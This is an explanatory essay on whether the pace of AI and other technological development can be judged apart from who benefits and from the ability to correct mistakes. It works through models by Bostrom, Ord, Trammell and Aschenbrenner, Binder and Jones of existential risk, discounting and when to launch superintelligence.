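# Can the speed of technological development be separated from who benefits and from the need to reflect and correct course?

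## What it would mean for speed to be a separate question

People who build, fund or regulate a powerful technology have some control over how soon it arrives. They have long disagreed about whether to hurry, and most of the recent argument concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some treat timing as a separate question. They would develop the technology as soon as possible, then share its gains and repair its damage as separate jobs. Others think timing partly determines who gains, who suffers and which mistakes people can still undo.

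Suppose a company has a treatment that appears to cure most cancers, and a regulator can license it today or ask for five more years of trials. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, according to Tristan Harris in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, so waiting could lead to up to 50 million preventable deaths. That figure assumes the treatment works on everyone and reaches everyone. If its price limits it to one patient in a hundred, the figure falls to about 500,000, and it begins to matter who those patients are. It also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. If a dangerous side effect turns up in the third year, patients can stop taking a daily pill, but they can't undo a single injection that altered their DNA.

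So the regulator has to consider speed, distribution and course correction together, unless it finds a reason not to. Distribution means who receives the gains of a technology and who bears its costs and risks. Course correction means noticing that a choice was mistaken and being able to change or reverse it. Speed means both how soon a technology reaches a given capability and how soon people take it up. As Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, companies could stop building more powerful AI models tomorrow, and the public could go on using today's models as before. A person can also want one kind of speed without the other. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called for "deliberate pacing" of the most advanced work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, while Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the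 calls for an AI slowdown*, quote him asking the industry to "accelerate and spread the benefits".

People disagree about how much repair to expect. *Society Is Not Software*, by Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass, describes a government adviser who would let AI spread at its own pace and legislate against each harm as it appeared, much as a software company releases a product and then patches it. Drawing on the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, Littlejohn replies that breaking a thing is so much easier than putting it back together that the innovator should carry the burden of proof.

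### Separable in judgement, separable in practice

Someone who calls speed a separate question could be making a claim about values or about what people can change. Speed is separable in judgement if the best speed doesn't depend on who benefits or on the ability to correct course. It is separable in practice if somebody can change the speed without changing either of those. These labels are not standard in the literature, but much of the disagreement depends on which claim is meant.

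An invented example illustrates the first. A society of ten people can release a technology now, which produces 100 units of total benefit, or in five years, which produces 50. Releasing it now does 4 units of harm to each person through accidents and disruption. Releasing it after five years of testing reduces that harm to 1 unit each.

| | All ten share the benefit equally | One person takes the whole benefit |
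|---|---|---|
| Release now | +6 for each | +96 for one, −4 for each of nine |
| Release in five years | +4 for each | +49 for one, −1 for each of nine |

With equal shares, everyone does better under release now. If one person takes the whole benefit, nine of the ten do better by waiting. The best speed depends on how one adds up the units. A planner who sums them gets 60 for release now and 40 for waiting under either distribution, so distribution doesn't affect that planner's choice of timing. Another planner might think that nobody can make real use of more than 20 units and count nothing above that. This planner also prefers release now under equal shares, by 60 to 40, but when one person takes the benefit, the totals become −16 for release now and +11 for waiting.

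The harms in the table are based on some ability to repair the damage. If nobody can repair anything and each harm doubles, releasing now yields 20 units in total and waiting yields 30. The planner who ignores distribution would then also prefer to wait. A judgement about speed can therefore be made without considering distribution and still depend on the ability to correct course.

The table also lets the planner pick a row and a column independently, which assumes that the two can be separated in practice. Critics of a slowdown have attacked that assumption directly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower gains at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable, the investor Michael Burry replied that slowing down benefits the incumbents, since competitors are catching up. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made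 a similar charge about countries, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance in advanced technology (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Both critics question motives, and neither estimates how far a slowdown would shift the gains. But it could plausibly shift them whatever anyone's motives are. Haste may also end up slowing development. Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that a disaster could set off a public backlash and excessive regulation.

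Speed can be a separate question in one sense but not the other. A government might think that the best speed depends on who gains, yet be able to use taxes to determine who gains at any speed. Or it might not care who gains, yet find that every change of speed changes who owns an industry.

### Karnofsky's ship

In the Cold Takes essay *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to separate these questions by comparing the world to a ship. He sorts efforts to improve life on board into five kinds. Rowing, which represents science, technology and economic growth, moves the ship faster towards wherever it is already going. Steering means anticipating what lies ahead and choosing a better destination. Anchoring holds the ship where it is. Equity seeks fairer relations among the people aboard, for instance through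 redistribution. Mutiny challenges the ship's whole premise and power structure.

Speed (rowing) and distribution (equity) are separate categories here, and a person can favour either, both or neither. Karnofsky favours a good deal of both, because he finds much of the progress so far hard to imagine without efforts to increase wealth and to spread it. His case for rowing is empirical, and he admits that he does not know why it has worked. Somebody in the year 0 would have had little reason to expect more wealth and technology to improve lives. They seem to have done so over the last couple of hundred years, but it is much less clear that they did in the several hundred thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. He does not assume that this record would hold for a dramatic acceleration, which he would approach "with caution rather than excitement".

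The categories distinguish kinds of work, but the value of one kind can depend on another. A mutineer thinks the wrong people or institutions are in charge, and so expects more wealth and technology to do harm, or at least no good. On this view, the value of speed depends on who holds power. Some critics of equity claim that redistribution slows growth and so hurts the people it is meant to help. Karnofsky has some sympathy for only one version of anchoring, which calls for gradual change so that people can correct course as they go.

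### A list of aims for policy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave a more detailed account in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018). They assume for the sake of analysis that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, might arrive this century, and ask what good policy would need. They use what they call a "vector field" approach, asking in which direction this prospect should shift the views people already hold, without defending a particular ethical theory. For example, they ask whether features of the situation should change how much weight someone gives to economic equality today. They group the resulting aims under four headings.

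| Heading | Aims in Bostrom and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Efficiency: the size of the pie | Expeditious progress; AI safety; drastic stabilising measures if global coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically; little turbulence |
| Allocation: who gets what | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; a small share for the many values that are cheap to satisfy; continuity |
| Population: the creation of new beings, especially digital minds | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated choices about how many beings to create |
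| Process: how societies decide | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptable rules and norms |

Speed comes up under efficiency, process and population. Under efficiency, expeditious progress means that safe superintelligence arrives eventually and that it arrives soon enough for people now alive to enjoy it. The paper leaves the balance between these two aims to each actor's values. Under process, the concern is whether governments can keep up. International norms and institutions usually take years or decades to build, so either governments learn to decide much faster or somebody moderates the pace of the technology. Population is also partly a matter of rate, since digital minds could multiply by copying far faster than any welfare system could adjust.

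Speed affects allocation most directly. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, from permutation, in which people's present rank no longer predicts their future rank. Both are more likely to become extreme during a rapid transition. Investors normally protect themselves by diversifying, but if change is fast enough, a new kind of asset may have made most of its gains before they can buy it. If the same invention arrived more slowly, different people could end up owning it.

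Two further arguments in the paper bear on whether distribution can wait. The first is that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of any risk of human extinction, so fairness requires that she get a share of the benefits if things go well. It seems to follow that a faster and more dangerous path increases what its builders owe her, and they could not compensate her afterward if it killed her.

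The other argument favours separation. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of output would be enough to pay every person $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, whether others receive any share matters much more than exactly how large it is. Distribution would then only require guaranteeing everyone a modest minimum, though someone with the power to provide it would still have to want to.

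### Hazard, discounting and whose interests count

Comparing an early release with a late one requires a way to express danger that builds up over time. A hazard is the chance per unit of time of a bad event, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 2 per cent a year gives a 9.6 per cent chance of the event within five years. State risk is risk that builds up in this way, with time spent at a given level of technology. Step risk comes from an advance itself, however fast people make it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the term to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and notes that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers "transition risk". Waiting adds to state risk, and it reduces step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer.

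Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is especially important in arguments about speed because it is the most extreme way course correction can fail, with nobody left after extinction to notice the mistake.

Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit five years away counts for about 86 per cent of the same benefit today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) keeps this pure preference for the present separate from the risk that a person dies before the benefit arrives. The hazard already covers that risk, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

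The sum also depends on whose interests it includes. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, while an impersonal view also counts those of people who might come to exist. Suppose that delaying a technology leads to one million deaths but lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. For the roughly eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 800,000 lives in expectation, so a person-affecting view that simply counts lives favours going ahead. An impersonal view also includes everyone who would never live if humanity went extinct, and the million deaths look small by comparison.

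The impersonal view does not always favour caution. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, if AI replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive but not an astronomical one, since intelligence from Earth could still spread through the universe. This argument only works for someone who values what the AI successors would do. Choosing between the two views is itself a choice about distribution, because it decides whether future people are among those who can gain or lose.

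Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts only the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. In a discussion titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that such a calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people will quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Someone replied in defence of "divide and conquer", arguing that if ethics is complicated, it may help to isolate one element at a time. That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but the analysis can't support a policy conclusion until somebody has put the other elements back.

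### The main positions

The simplest position on AI is to go as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in his manifesto, quoted in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Harris, at the Center for Humane Technology, questions whether AI would deliver the promised cures.

Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom would develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still regards that as accelerationism and finds it abhorrent.

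Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains in the most advanced systems without stopping those gains for good. Amodei wants this so that safety work and public deliberation have time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing development as both infeasible and undesirable.

Supporters of a halt would not build the technology at all for now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, though Bostrom reads them as open to building it after a very long delay. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* describes a similar case for waiting until people are far more confident that it is safe.

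Differential technological development changes the direction of technology rather than its overall speed. As Cold Takes explains it, people should develop some technologies as quickly as possible and others as slowly as possible, or at least delay the dangerous ones until the technologies that make them safer exist. A supporter could want faster work on vaccines and slower work on engineered pathogens at the same time.

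## Whether arriving sooner makes the long-term future better

Anyone who gives moral weight to future people has an apparent reason to hurry. If advanced technology will eventually let far more people live good lives, a year of delay loses the lives that the year would have held. Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Suppose computers around each star could together perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ minds at a time, so a century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, his lower estimate assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion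 lives.

Bostrom still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it. Extinction loses all of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1 per cent of the future in expectation. Bostrom therefore holds that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

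So the best speed depends almost entirely on the risk of a mistake that causes extinction, rather than on the value of arriving early. The calculation assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live. It doesn't work on a person-affecting view, since the people now alive would die during the wait. It also doesn't show that delay reduces the risk. If waiting made extinction more likely, the same reasoning would favour speed.

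### Ord's two endings

The loss Bostrom attributes to delay comes from stars burning out on a schedule nobody on Earth can affect. Toby Ord asks what happens if the timing of humanity's end depends on its own progress instead. He makes his argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, and gives the mathematics in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

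Let v(t) be the value of the world per year at time t, and let humanity's future end at T. The total value of the future is the area under the curve from now until T. Suppose a burst of effort moves every kind of progress, including science, institutions and moral norms, forward by *a* years. At each date the world is then where it would otherwise have been *a* years later, so the new curve is v(t + a).

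The two futures can be compared by dividing the area into three slices. Slice A covers the next *a* years, slice B runs from there to T, and slice C covers the *a* years after T that humanity would have had if it had lasted that long. Without the burst, the future is worth A + B. With it, the world skips A. If the end date stays fixed, perhaps because an asteroid arrives on a set day, humanity reaches C before the end and the future is worth B + C. If the end moves forward, because some invention destroys humanity soon after its discovery, the future is worth only B.

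A world with five years left shows the effect. Its value starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| One year ahead, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| One year ahead, end also one year earlier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none | 14 |

For a longer future and a short burst, slices A and C are narrow enough to approximate as height times width, so A is about a × v(0) and C is about a × v(T). If the end date is fixed, the gain is about a × (v(T) − v(0)). If the end date moves, the loss is about a × v(0). Ord compares that loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

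Suppose value rises steadily from 1 to 10 over a thousand years, and progress is brought forward by one year. This gains about 9 if the end date is fixed, and loses about 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. The expected gain is therefore positive if the chance of a fixed date is above 10 per cent. A one-year delay has the opposite effect, losing about 9 if the date is fixed and gaining about 1 if it moves. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is likelier. He counts the death of the sun and natural catastrophes as endings with fixed dates, and nuclear war, exhausted resources and accumulated bureaucracy as endings that move with progress.

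The length of the future doesn't appear in either formula. If value peaks at 10, a year's advance gains about 9 whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. Reducing the risk of extinction, however, becomes more valuable the longer the future is, which again supports Bostrom's conclusion. For a million-year future, Ord estimates that a one-year advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term, and he thinks the latter is much more achievable.

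A permanent increase in the rate of progress would matter more, because its effect keeps growing. If progress in the thousand-year example were permanently 1 per cent faster, the gain with a fixed end would be about 45 and the loss with a moving end about 54. But few inventions change the rate permanently. Most would have been made later anyway, so inventing them early only brings progress forward by the time saved. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks it was probably bound to happen. The phonetic alphabet emerged only once, which makes it a better candidate for a lasting change.

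### Replies to Ord

Economists usually discount future value, which can turn Ord's loss into a gain. At 3 per cent a year, the loss of 1 in the thousand-year example becomes a gain of about 0.3, because the final year counts for less than a trillionth of its undiscounted value while the small improvements in the coming decades count almost in full. Discounting also shrinks Bostrom's exchange rate, making one percentage point of survival worth only about four months of delay.

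Ord replies that the case for progress then rests on earlier people mattering more than later ones, rather than on the future being better overall. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit came if it went to somebody else. Uncertainty about the future is a better reason to discount, but it is partly uncertainty about when humanity will end, which is itself the point in question.

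A person could reject discounting and judge progress only by its effects over the next few centuries. In the thousand-year example, moving progress forward by a year makes every year before the end slightly better, and those gains add up to 1.8 over the first two hundred years. The loss, a year worth 10, comes at the end of the millennium. This reply is therefore correct about the people living in those first centuries. The timing of the loss also explains why Ord isn't moved by the historical evidence that progress has improved lives. That evidence concerns the years before the end, so it can't show whether progress has also brought the end closer.

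Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord would welcome such an argument, but he notes that natural threats pose little extinction risk, while progress seems to be adding larger risks. His result also depends on v(0), the value of the present, being positive. If it is negative, perhaps because the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good, skipping a year is an improvement even if humanity's end also comes sooner.

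The most practical reply is to pursue differential development, advancing some parts of progress instead of everything together. Ord accepts this but points out an awkward consequence for people who favour progress in general. If advancing everything is harmful and advancing some parts is beneficial, advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. He suspects that we should speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps delay technology and economic growth.

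Another reply is that humanity may not have the definite end date that Ord's simplest model assumes. If people instead face some chance of catastrophe each year, skipping a year of progress may also skip that year's danger, and Ord agrees that this could make the advance worthwhile again. Whether it does depends on how technology affects the danger.

### Why faster growth could be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, models this question, beginning with state risk, which builds up with time. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year. The total chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent if this stage lasts 100 years and about 4.9 per cent if it lasts 50. Faster growth may raise next year's risk, by bringing a more dangerous technology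 forward, and still reduce the total risk.

Cumulative risk over the whole future is the area under the hazard curve, and the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e to the power of minus that area. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the area is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero quickly enough. In that case, leaping ahead removes part of that area and improves the odds of survival. If the area is infinite, catastrophe comes eventually at any ordinary speed, so a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely. But acceleration could make it come sooner, which matters to anyone who cares how long humanity lasts as well as whether it survives.

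Permanent stagnation is the worst case in this model, because any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain given enough time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924 again and again. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but each replay would again include the nuclear standoffs and biotechnology that came later.

None of this gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. To provide one, the model adds a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Technology *A* sets the most people could consume, and they consume a share *x* of it. The hazard is a constant times A^α × x^β, so better technology raises it and consuming a smaller share lowers it. The model requires β to be larger than α, so a society that held its consumption steady and spent all further growth on safety would get safer.

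Early on, people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a great deal to them and their future is worth relatively little. The planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Works in Progress' *securing posterity* explains that environmental economists had theorised a similar pattern for pollution, and that in the version for existential risk, the hazard starts to fall even though society is impatient.

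Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. The value of the future levels off, while the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more keeps shrinking towards zero. The planner therefore keeps giving up consumption for safety until the hazard is falling exponentially, and survival is possible. When γ is 1, the hazard falls too slowly. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

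Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5 and technology growing at 2 per cent a year. Their simulation starts in 1949 and has a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year today, which begins to fall around the middle of this century. The chance of survival from now on is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. They picked some of these inputs to make the curve easy to read, so the result is not a forecast. But by Bostrom's exchange rate, the gain in survival is worth nearly a hundredth of the future, while arriving ten years earlier is worth only one hundred-millionth, so nearly all of any value speed has here comes from safety.

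Faster growth can also lower risk before it arrives, because a planner who expects a better future has more reason to protect it and so tightens safety policy in advance. This argument supports growth together with regulation, since growth lowers risk in the model partly by bringing forward severe regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that nothing in their paper supports the view that society should never accept heavy restrictions on risky technology.

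### When faster becomes more dangerous

Going faster doesn't reduce step risk in the same way. If each new technology carries a risk of catastrophe, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, going faster adds risk. And if all the danger comes from new experiments, the safest course is to stop doing them.

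The latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2025) gives more weight to this trade-off. They look for the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk and conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, but increases risk beyond it.

An invented example shows how such a rate arises. Humanity must take 100 steps to reach safety, and state risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Step risk adds 0.025 per cent a year at a speed of one step a year, and it quadruples whenever the speed doubles.

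| Steps per year | Years to safety | Total state risk | Total step risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 25 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

Each total is a yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years, which slightly overstates the probability. A society taking one step a year should speed up, and one taking four steps a year should slow down. Stopping would be worst, because state risk would build up forever.

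2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business essay about the new version, quotes its statement that the safest growth rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all" and concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That doesn't follow, because a positive safest rate rules out permanent stagnation as the safest option but doesn't establish whether the world is now going slower or faster than that rate. Finding out requires estimating both kinds of risk.

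Acceleration can be safer even with step risk, because faster development gives a planner a reason to spend more on safety. How much this helps depends on whether one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way at the time, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula leans towards measures like wastewater monitoring, and that in other plausible models policy might not make acceleration safer.

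Their result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which safety improves independently of technology and only the dangerous technology accelerates. The hazard is A × x, where *x* is now an index of danger that falls as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A decision to speed up or slow down AI alone is much closer to this case than to an acceleration of all technology, so the model's headline result isn't enough to decide it.

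The assumption about policy may be the hardest to satisfy. It amounts to assuming that course correction works, since the planner notices the danger, weighs it correctly and tightens the rules as soon as doing so is worthwhile. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that others think actual policy falls far short of this, and they accept that poor policy could weaken or even reverse their result. In their state-risk model, slowing down would lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of growing rich sooner.

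*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a case in which transformative AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk, and the hazard rises with consumption. In one version the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds a roughly constant amount to it each year. Faster growth then makes extinction more likely. If extra consumption loses its value quickly (γ above 1, as defined above), a human planner choosing whether to allow such a world would accept very little risk of extinction, however much growth it would bring. Survival is possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model under the same condition on γ, because a rich society has little to gain from more consumption and much to lose, so it will choose safety if it can. The two models differ mainly in whether anyone can make that choice.

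### One curve for everybody

All these arguments use a single quantity for how well humanity is doing at each moment. Bostrom counts lives, Ord draws a curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one planner one level of consumption. The total is the same however people share the gains, and it doesn't show which generations gain and which lose. In the five-year table, bringing the end forward makes each of the first four years better by 1 and takes the entire fifth year away from whoever would have lived in it, but these changes appear in the total only as a net loss of 1.

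Ord's v(t) can count inequality at a given time as bad, which would lower the curve whenever gains were badly shared. But in his model, advancing progress shifts the whole curve earlier, so the world goes through the same distributions sooner. If going faster changed who owned the new technology, the curve would change shape, and his formula for an advance would no longer apply.

How growth is distributed could also affect whether it leads to safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth leads to safety because people who consume more are willing to give up more consumption to stay alive. If nearly all the growth went to a small group, most people would be no richer and no more willing to pay for safety than before. The small group might pay for it themselves, or they might oppose safety rules because they own the companies the rules would restrict. A model with a single planner can't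 distinguish these cases, although they could lead to very different levels of risk at the same rate of growth.

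## How long to wait when delay costs lives, and for whom

Bostrom's 2003 argument for accepting very long delays doesn't work on a person-affecting view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks how long it would be best to wait on that view. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could prevent most of those deaths, but one that didn't could kill everyone.

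Bostrom compares the decision about when to build superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, and the risk adds up over the months. An operation is far more likely to kill the patient that day, but it offers many healthy years if it succeeds. Depending on the odds, the patient might have the operation now or wait for a more skilful surgeon. In Bostrom's view, people who refuse superintelligence still have a condition that will kill them. This makes the decision different from Russian roulette, to which other writers have compared it, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

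### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He estimates that without it the average person would live another 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

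If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 years if x is below 97 per cent.

The threshold is so high because the model assumes that medicine ends ageing. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if quality of life also doubled. The general condition is x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

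Passing this test doesn't make today the best time to launch. At a risk of 50 per cent, launching today gives 700 expected years, far more than 40, but a later, safer launch might give even more.

### How much risk to accept at launch

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk over time. Let p be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and r the yearly rate at which p falls. Waiting another year lowers the risk by r × p, but it also brings a chance of m₀ × (1 − p) of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The year spent waiting is also a year of life, which reduces this loss by a small amount, m₁. The best time to launch is when the gain from waiting no longer exceeds the remaining loss, which happens at p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

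The table below applies this formula to three invented people, using illustrative numbers that don't come from Bostrom. The risk starts at 50 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, and a successful launch gives each person 1,400 expected years.

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Best risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Under a month |
| 40 | 19% | 9.5 years |
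| 60 | 14% | 13 years |

For the person with 40 years left, waiting 9.5 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900. (Bostrom gives 9.4 years for this case, because he treats 10 per cent as the fall over a whole year.) But no single date suits all three people. A 9.5-year wait gives the person with 10 years left a 61 per cent chance of dying before the launch. A launch within a month exposes the person with 60 years left to a risk of almost 50 per cent, which a longer wait would have reduced to 14 per cent.

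In this example, raising the figure of 1,400 years to a million would bring the best launch date for the middle person forward by less than four months. A larger gain makes it more urgent to reach the launch alive, but it also means that more is lost if the launch fails, and the two effects nearly cancel. Some readers on LessWrong had called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one thought that a million years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases.

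Another reader worried that a planner who repeated the calculation every year would postpone the launch forever, since the people alive would always have about 40 years left. This doesn't happen if the risk keeps falling, because the formula sets a level of risk at which to launch, and the risk gets closer to that level each year.

The best wait is longer when safety research moves at a moderate speed than when it is very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom finds it best to launch immediately if research reduces the risk by 1 per cent a year, because waiting achieves so little. The best wait is 9.4 years at 10 per cent a year, but only 1.7 years at 90 per cent, because the risk soon becomes small. If research makes no progress, it's best to launch at once even when the risk is 95 per cent, but at 99 per cent it's better never to launch.

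### Discounting and the value of later years

In these results, the thousandth year of a life counts as much as the coming one. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in three stages. He first discounts future years at 3 per cent, then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally lets each extra year add less value than the one before. The table shows the best wait when the starting risk is 50 per cent. Each column keeps the changes from the columns to its left.

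| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good | Diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting encourages waiting here because it reduces the value of the extra years a launch could bring. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and 40 expected years count as about 18. The threshold for launching today rather than never therefore falls from 97 per cent to about 44. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

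The last column reflects an ordinary kind of caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom bases his measure of this caution on research into how people value years of life. By that measure, before any discounting, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, though it is 35 times as long.

The waits in the second and third rows change by a few years at most, but in the first row the best choice goes from launching now to waiting 29 years and back again. So if safety research is slow, the best date depends heavily on how people value distant years, which they may disagree about. Even a moderate wait can end in a very dangerous launch. In the last column, with risk falling by 10 per cent a year, people wait 8.4 years and then accept a 21 per cent chance that everyone dies.

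### Counting humanity's survival, or counting consumption

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) has a similar structure, but it counts the survival of humanity as a whole. In this model, the only reason not to wait is that something else might cause human extinction in the meantime. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose a launch has an 80 per cent chance of success, and another year of research would raise this to 81 per cent. That's a proportional improvement of 1.25 per cent, so it's worth waiting if the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is below 1.25 per cent.

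If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, and the launch risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year, Binder's condition gives a wait of about 39 years and a launch risk of about 1 per cent. The person with 40 years left wanted to wait 9.5 years and accept a launch risk of 19 per cent. Nearly all of this difference arises because ordinary deaths count as a cost of waiting in Bostrom's model but not in Binder's condition, since they don't affect humanity's survival.

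Binder noticed that people who care mainly about their own survival will therefore launch earlier than is best for humanity. A government that fears destruction in a war might accept a 20 per cent risk, when 1 per cent would be best for the species. Better safety techniques could then increase the danger, because if they reduced the risk from 30 per cent to 15, the government would go ahead with a launch it would otherwise have put off.

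The economist Charles Jones instead considers what people would risk for economic growth. *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden's 2024 summary of Jones's paper, describes a model in which society can switch on an AI that produces unusually fast growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society decides in advance how long to run the AI, and growth stops when it is switched off. Bostrom notes that the best running time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

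An example with invented numbers shows why. In the example, an AI raises consumption by 8 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing extinction. At today's standard of living, people value a year of life at five times what they consume in that year, so the risk is as bad for them as losing 5 per cent of their consumption. The 8 per cent gain is larger, so another year of AI is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth eight times what they consume in it, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

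How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should leave the AI on for about 37 years, at a total extinction risk of 31 per cent. If γ is 2, it should turn the AI off after about five years, at a total risk of 5 per cent.

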